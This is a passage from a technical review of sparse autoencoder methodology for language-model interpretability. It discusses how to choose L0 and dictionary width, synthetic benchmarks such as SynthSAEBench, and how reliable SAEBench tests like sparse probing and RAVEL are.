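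Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the training process, but these SAEs also do not meet the first condition. The inputs have length 1, so an error of 0.148 means that about 15% of an activation's squared length is unexplained. It may not be possible to reconstruct the activations accurately using only 40 of 4,096 directions at a time. If so, better training would not make the result unique.

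### Best for which data?

The theorems so far assume an exact or nearly exact description. Dorrell's condition for the optimum of an idealized SAE, described earlier, does not. For two latents whose directions have cosine $c$, it requires that

$$-c \in \text{the range of } \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2 - \min z_2} \text{ on inputs where } z_1 = 0$$

and the same with the latents exchanged. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the latents' values, $\bar{z}_2$ is the average of $z_2$, and the range includes everything between its lowest and highest points.

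Suppose latent 2 has value 1 on 10% of inputs and is otherwise zero. If it takes both values while latent 1 is off, the range runs from -1 to 9, and the condition allows any angle between the two directions. If latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, as "labrador" fires only with "dog", the range shrinks to just -1. The condition then requires $c = 1$, so the two latents would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary of this kind cannot keep separate latents for a parent and its child.

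The apparent conflict with the nested theorem of Peng and colleagues comes from a difference in objectives. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and assume the limit leaves room for both parent and child. Dorrell penalizes the sum of the latents' values, so merging the parent into the child always lowers the penalty. Which dictionary is best therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures sparsity.

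Dorrell also derives a condition under which extra latents stop helping. If a dictionary is locally optimal and leaves an error of length at most $\lambda$ on every input, where $\lambda$ is half the weight of the sparsity penalty, no wider dictionary has a lower loss. This gives an exact stopping point for width, but that point changes with the penalty.

Dorrell applied the pairwise condition to an SAE trained on GPT-2. Among about 3,700 latents, no pair violated it on the kind of web text used in training, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent that fired on islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in code, always together with a latent for stray spaces. An SAE can therefore be close to optimal for one collection of text and not for another, even with the same language model. Satisfying the condition also does not show that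 the latents are the model's features, since a dictionary with absorption can satisfy it too.

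## Do the criteria agree with independent tests of quality?

The criteria agree only partly with independent tests, and the tests have flaws. On the largest synthetic data set, SAEs learn the most accurate directions at a higher L0 than the one at which their latents fire most accurately, and neither measure clearly identifies the true L0. On language models, sparse probing supports the L0 that $c_{\text{dec}}$ indicates, but SAEs of different widths score best on other tests, and on several of those tests partly random SAEs score close to trained ones.

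### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions are random, apart from a short adjustment that reduces their overlap. The largest absolute cosine between a feature and any other averages about 0.15, which they estimate is the overlap that a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. For each artificial activation, the generator takes these steps:

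1. Draw a number $g_i$ for every feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features.
2. Mark feature $i$ as present if $g_i$ is above the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's firing probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.
3. Draw a strength for each present feature, averaging between 4 and 5.
4. Remove every feature whose parent is absent, keep at most one child of each parent, and scale the child's strength by its parent's.
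5. Add up the directions, weighted by their strengths, and a constant offset.

A feature with a probability of 0.4 is present when its number is above 0.25, and a feature with a probability of 0.0005 is present when its number is above 3.29. The correlations come from 25 random factors that all features share. With the standard settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of only about 0.05.

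The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It consists of 128 trees, each with a root feature that has four children, followed by two more levels that branch the same way. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parent. Firing probabilities fall from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, and the true L0 is 34.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, so its best L0 may be below 34. By a rough calculation from the stated probabilities, the 4,096 most common features account for about two-thirds of all feature activations, or about 23 per input. This assumes that the hierarchy removes common and rare features in the same proportion.

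### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, as earlier studies had found on language models.

Simple counting explains much of this. Suppose that an input contains $c$ features for which the dictionary has latents, that $\ell$ latents fire, and that $h$ of them are correct. Pooled over all latents,

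$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{\ell}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h}{\ell + c}$$

where $F_1$ is the usual way to combine precision and recall into one score. Since $h$ cannot exceed $\ell$ or $c$, L0 limits all three. The table gives the limits for $c = 23$. They apply only roughly to the benchmark, which computes the scores for each latent and then averages them.

| L0 | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest $F_1$ |
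|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 65% | 0.79 |
| 23 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 34 | 68% | 100% | 0.81 |
| 45 | 51% | 100% | 0.68 |

By this count, $F_1$ should peak near an L0 of 23. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports scores for 35 SAEs of five types, each at seven L0s from 15 to 45. For Matryoshka SAEs, $F_1$ peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. For JumpReLU, BatchTopK, ReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs, it was highest at the lowest L0 and fell from there. (A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the remaining error.)

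By the formula, one more active latent raises $F_1$ only if its chance of being correct is above half the current $F_1$. For an SAE with an $F_1$ of 0.8, a steady decline as L0 rises therefore means fewer than 40% of the additional activations are correct. These SAEs start making many mistakes well before they have found all the features they could. The Matryoshka peak does not clearly indicate the right L0 either, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the low scores at small L0 to dead latents.

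The mistakes are avoidable in principle. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, reached an average $F_1$ of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features when trained on the activations with the correct labels. The best SAE reached about 0.88.

### The accuracy of the directions

The benchmark's other main score pairs latents with features one to one, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. It doesn't depend on when latents fire. The score ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the 35 SAEs. For every SAE type, it rose slowly or leveled off as L0 increased.

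So even a researcher who knew all the true features would get conflicting results about which L0 to choose. For a BatchTopK SAE, $F_1$ is better at an L0 of 15, while the directions are about as good or better at 45. Neither score would lead the researcher to choose 34 or 23.

This differs from the fifty-feature data, where an SAE with too few latents had its most monosemantic latents when L0 equaled the number of features it could cover. The features in that data were at right angles to each other. In SynthSAEBench, features overlap and many have no latent, so additional active latents can always reduce some of the remaining error. The theory of mixing does not predict which directions this favors.

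The benchmark does confirm that reconstruction is a poor guide to quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did badly on both the direction score and $F_1$. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained even more variance, but both scores fell.

### L0s of 20 and 100

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with $k$ or the target L0 set to 20 or 100. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

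| SAE type | Recovery at 20 | Recovery at 100 | Variance explained at 20 | Variance explained at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 90% | 95% |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 80% | 89% |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 84% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 77% | 84% |

Recovery was better at an L0 of 100 than at 20 for all four types. If the dictionaries were wide enough for all the features, this result fits the account of mixing, because 20 is 41% below the true L0 and the earlier experiments found that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. If the dictionaries had only a few thousand latents, an L0 of 20 would be about right and 100 far too high, so the result would count against that account.

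The dictionary width is unclear. Korznikov and colleagues report using the same hyperparameters as for their own synthetic data, which would mean 3,200 latents. But if the features were at right angles, 3,200 latents could reach an average cosine of at most $\sqrt{3{,}200 / 16{,}384}$, or 0.44, over all the features. The features in SynthSAEBench overlap too little to raise this to 0.825, so either the dictionaries were wider or the average leaves out many features.

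In both cases, the activation rule mattered more than L0. TopK SAEs recovered features better at an L0 of 20 than any other type did at 100. None of the SAEs had an L0 between 20 and 100, so the results cannot show whether recovery peaks at 34.

### Probing, descriptions and edits on language models

For real activations, most researchers rely on SAEBench, a suite of tests that includes two versions of sparse probing. The original uses five data sets, and a newer one, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), uses 113. In the sweeps described earlier, with 32,768 latents, sparse probing worked best at an L0 near 200, about where $c_{\text{dec}}$ had its minimum or elbow.

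The suite also includes automated interpretability and RAVEL. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. RAVEL tests causal editing by changing latents to alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, and checking that other facts stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at L0s from 80 to 320. The RAVEL score was about 0.72 to 0.74 at L0s from 160 to 320, so it gives little reason to prefer any L0 in that range.

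The tests also give conflicting results about width. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives scores, each averaged over five runs of the test, for two published Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, five latents | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 |
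| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL, effect on the right fact only | 0.696 | 0.706 |

The narrower SAE scores better on the original version of sparse probing, while the wider one scores better on automated interpretability and RAVEL. Apart from the tie, these differences are too large to be explained by variation between runs of the same test. They may not be due to width alone, because the paper gives the L0 of the narrower SAE (about 125) but not of the wider one.

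### Checking the tests against known features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also checks whether SAEBench scores reflect an SAE's quality. It recreates three of SAEBench's tests on SynthSAEBench, where each SAE's true quality is known, and computes the rank correlation between test scores and true quality across the 35 SAEs.

Besides sparse probing, it covers two tests that switch off latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. It then switches off the latents for the unwanted property and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for one class and checks whether classifiers for similar classes still work.

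| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with direction accuracy | Correlation with $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | -0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | -0.64 | -0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | -0.03 | -0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | -0.49 |

Sparse probing does best, although its scores track the accuracy of the latents' directions more closely than the accuracy of their firing. The classifier learns its own cutoff for each latent, so it can ignore weak activations that should not be there. Sparse probing therefore penalizes an L0 that is too high only lightly. With sixteen latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores barely separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

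SCR and TPP are poor measures of SAE quality. The paper includes a perfect SAE, whose latents have the true directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even when the test removed the standard ten latents. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, although training should improve an SAE.

These correlations mix differences in L0 with differences between types of SAE, whereas a researcher choosing L0 usually compares SAEs of one type. Further experiments come closer to that situation, using three variants of the data and five new SAEs at a range of L0s for each. In two variants, sparse probing ranked the SAEs almost exactly as direction accuracy did, with correlations of 0.90 and 1.00. In the third, where features fired half as often, the correlation was zero. The paper explains that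 direction accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with L0 in this variant, but the same is true whenever the best L0 is in the middle of the range. Sparse probing may therefore follow direction accuracy well when both rise with L0 but fail to when direction accuracy peaks in the middle, though five SAEs per variant are too few to be sure.

### Damaged and partly random SAEs

In the control, shuffling decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE changed the scores for both versions of sparse probing and for automated interpretability by no more than 0.001, but lowered the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing and automated interpretability therefore depend only on when latents fire, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ depends only on the decoder. The agreement between these tests and $c_{\text{dec}}$ on an L0 near 200 is more informative because a shared calculation could not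 have produced it.

An SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on the newer version of sparse probing, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE with the same L0. This leaves a range of about 0.14 for any effect of L0 or width, and noise can hide small differences within it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that, with a single run of each test, two SAEs must differ by 0.035 on the original version with one latent for the difference to be reliable, but by only 0.004 on the newer version.

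Korznikov and colleagues test less extreme controls, in which only part of the SAE is random. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays close to a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
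| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They conclude that good scores do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. For sparse probing, the random decoder is weak evidence for this, because the encoder is still trained and the test doesn't use the decoder. The random encoder is a better control, and it closed most of the gap between guessing (0.50) and the fully trained SAE.

In the SAE that stays close to a random start, each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial value. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can still turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6. This is a large change toward the feature, because random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles. The SAE's RAVEL score may therefore reflect real learning, even though no latent is likely to match a feature exactly.

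Tests also differ in how well they separate SAEs that are known to differ. The reliability study followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, of two types and with $k$ at 50 and 100. The ratio of the variation between SAEs to the variation between successive checkpoints of the same SAE was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for the newer version of sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Reconstruction error cannot identify the best L0 in a sweep, so the newer version of sparse probing is the most reliable test in the suite for that purpose.

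### An audit that presumes the trade-off

Mencattini and colleagues judge SAEBench by a different standard. Their theory says that less mixing costs a higher L0 or a higher error, so they expect a valid measure of mixing to show the same trade-off. They take published SAEs on Gemma and look at pairs in which SAE $i$ is at least as good as SAE $j$ on both counts:

$$R_i \le R_j \quad \text{and} \quad D_i \le D_j, \quad \text{with at least one strict}$$

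Here $R$ is L0 and $D$ is the reconstruction error. The prediction is that $i$, the sparser or more accurate member of the pair, mixes features more than the other member. A pair violates the prediction if $i$ scores as less mixed on the test. Random scores would violate it in half of the pairs.

| Test | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
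| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used test clearly follows the expected direction and that automated interpretability, the most expensive test, departs from it the most. But this conclusion assumes that the trade-off holds for individual pairs of trained SAEs, which their theorem does not establish. The theorem concerns only the least mixing that any SAE can achieve within given limits on L0 and error. Its proof also works if mixing is replaced with any other score, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

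The audit also mostly compares SAEs that differ in more than L0. Two SAEs of the same type and width would not normally form a pair, because the one with the lower L0 normally has the higher error. A typical pair is a wide SAE and a narrow one. In the TopK results for Gemma-2-2B given at the start, an SAE with 65,536 latents had an error of 2.35 at an L0 of 20, while one with 4,096 latents had an error of 2.50 at an L0 of 40. By the audit's reasoning, the narrow SAE should mix features less, but in the experiments on feature hedging, narrow dictionaries mixed features more.

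A violation rate of 89% may therefore mean only that automated interpretability gives wide dictionaries better scores, and they may deserve them. The two Gemma Scope SAEs fit this reading, since the wider one scored better on automated interpretability and the narrower one scored better on the original version of sparse probing. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that passing their audit would not prove a test valid, and that the audit is not a definitive measurement of interpretability.

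### Agreement between training runs

A researcher could also train each SAE several times from different random seeds and choose the width and L0 at which the runs agree best. This needs no labels, and some evidence from synthetic data supports it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations using between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with 60 active on average. They trained seven kinds of dictionary and found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the latents' values.

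Low agreement between runs is a useful warning. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs with the correct $k$ recovered the true feature directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for 3,072 features, but only 0.81 for 6,144 and 0.23 for 9,216. Runs that fail this badly rarely fail in the same way, so comparing them reveals the problem even when the true features are unknown.

But the correlation comes from comparing methods on easy and hard data. Runs agreed with each other and were correct only where the features were easy to find. This does not show that agreement is highest at the true L0, which would require comparing L0s on the same data.

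To test their own method, ConSDL, Choi and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, each at L0s of about 32, 64 and 128, with three seeds per combination. They used the same grid for GPT-2 and two vision models. ConSDL replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for every activation, then corrects the sizes of the chosen values and penalizes similar directions among latents that fire together. Averaged over the grid and the four models, the agreement between directions was 0.84 for ConSDL and about 0.71 for the six kinds of SAE they compared it with.

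Copies of the same direction could mislead a researcher who used such a grid to select a dictionary. The table compares versions of the method with 12,288 latents and an L0 of roughly 110 to 130. A latent is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another.

| Model and version | Agreement between directions | Near-copies | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, optimization only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 25% |
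| CLIP, with corrected values | 0.85 | 5,564 | 55% |
| CLIP, full method | 0.78 | 1 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M, with corrected values | 0.84 | 3,191 | 74% |
| Pythia-160M, full method | 0.81 | 0 | 100% |

On both models, the version with the highest agreement between runs has thousands of nearly identical directions. These copies raise the average agreement because they repeat a few easy directions that every run finds. When Choi and colleagues removed the copies, agreement fell for the version with corrected values but stayed high for the full method.

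Average agreement can also favor dictionaries that are too narrow, since the most common features are the easiest to find again. Counting the latents that recur may instead favor wider dictionaries. If 90% of 3,072 latents recur and 60% of 12,288 do, the narrow dictionary has the higher average, but the wide one has almost three times as many recurring latents. For ConSDL, the number of latents with a cosine above 0.7 across seeds kept growing with width, but for most other methods it grew more slowly or leveled off.

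Higher agreement does not necessarily make latents better detectors. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, ConSDL and BatchTopK both scored 0.73 on sparse probing with one latent. With five latents, BatchTopK scored 0.80 and ConSDL 0.78.

The more basic problem is that runs can agree on a wrong dictionary. PCA gives the same directions every time if their variances differ, but those directions usually combine many features. In the earlier example of an SAE with a single latent and two nested features, there is one best direction, and it mixes the two features. Every successful run would find that direction, so agreement would be perfect. Agreement indicates that training has a stable solution, but when L0 is too low, that solution may mix features. Testing whether agreement can guide the choice of L0 would require training several seeds at each L0 on data like SynthSAEBench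 and checking whether agreement and recovery peak at the same L0.
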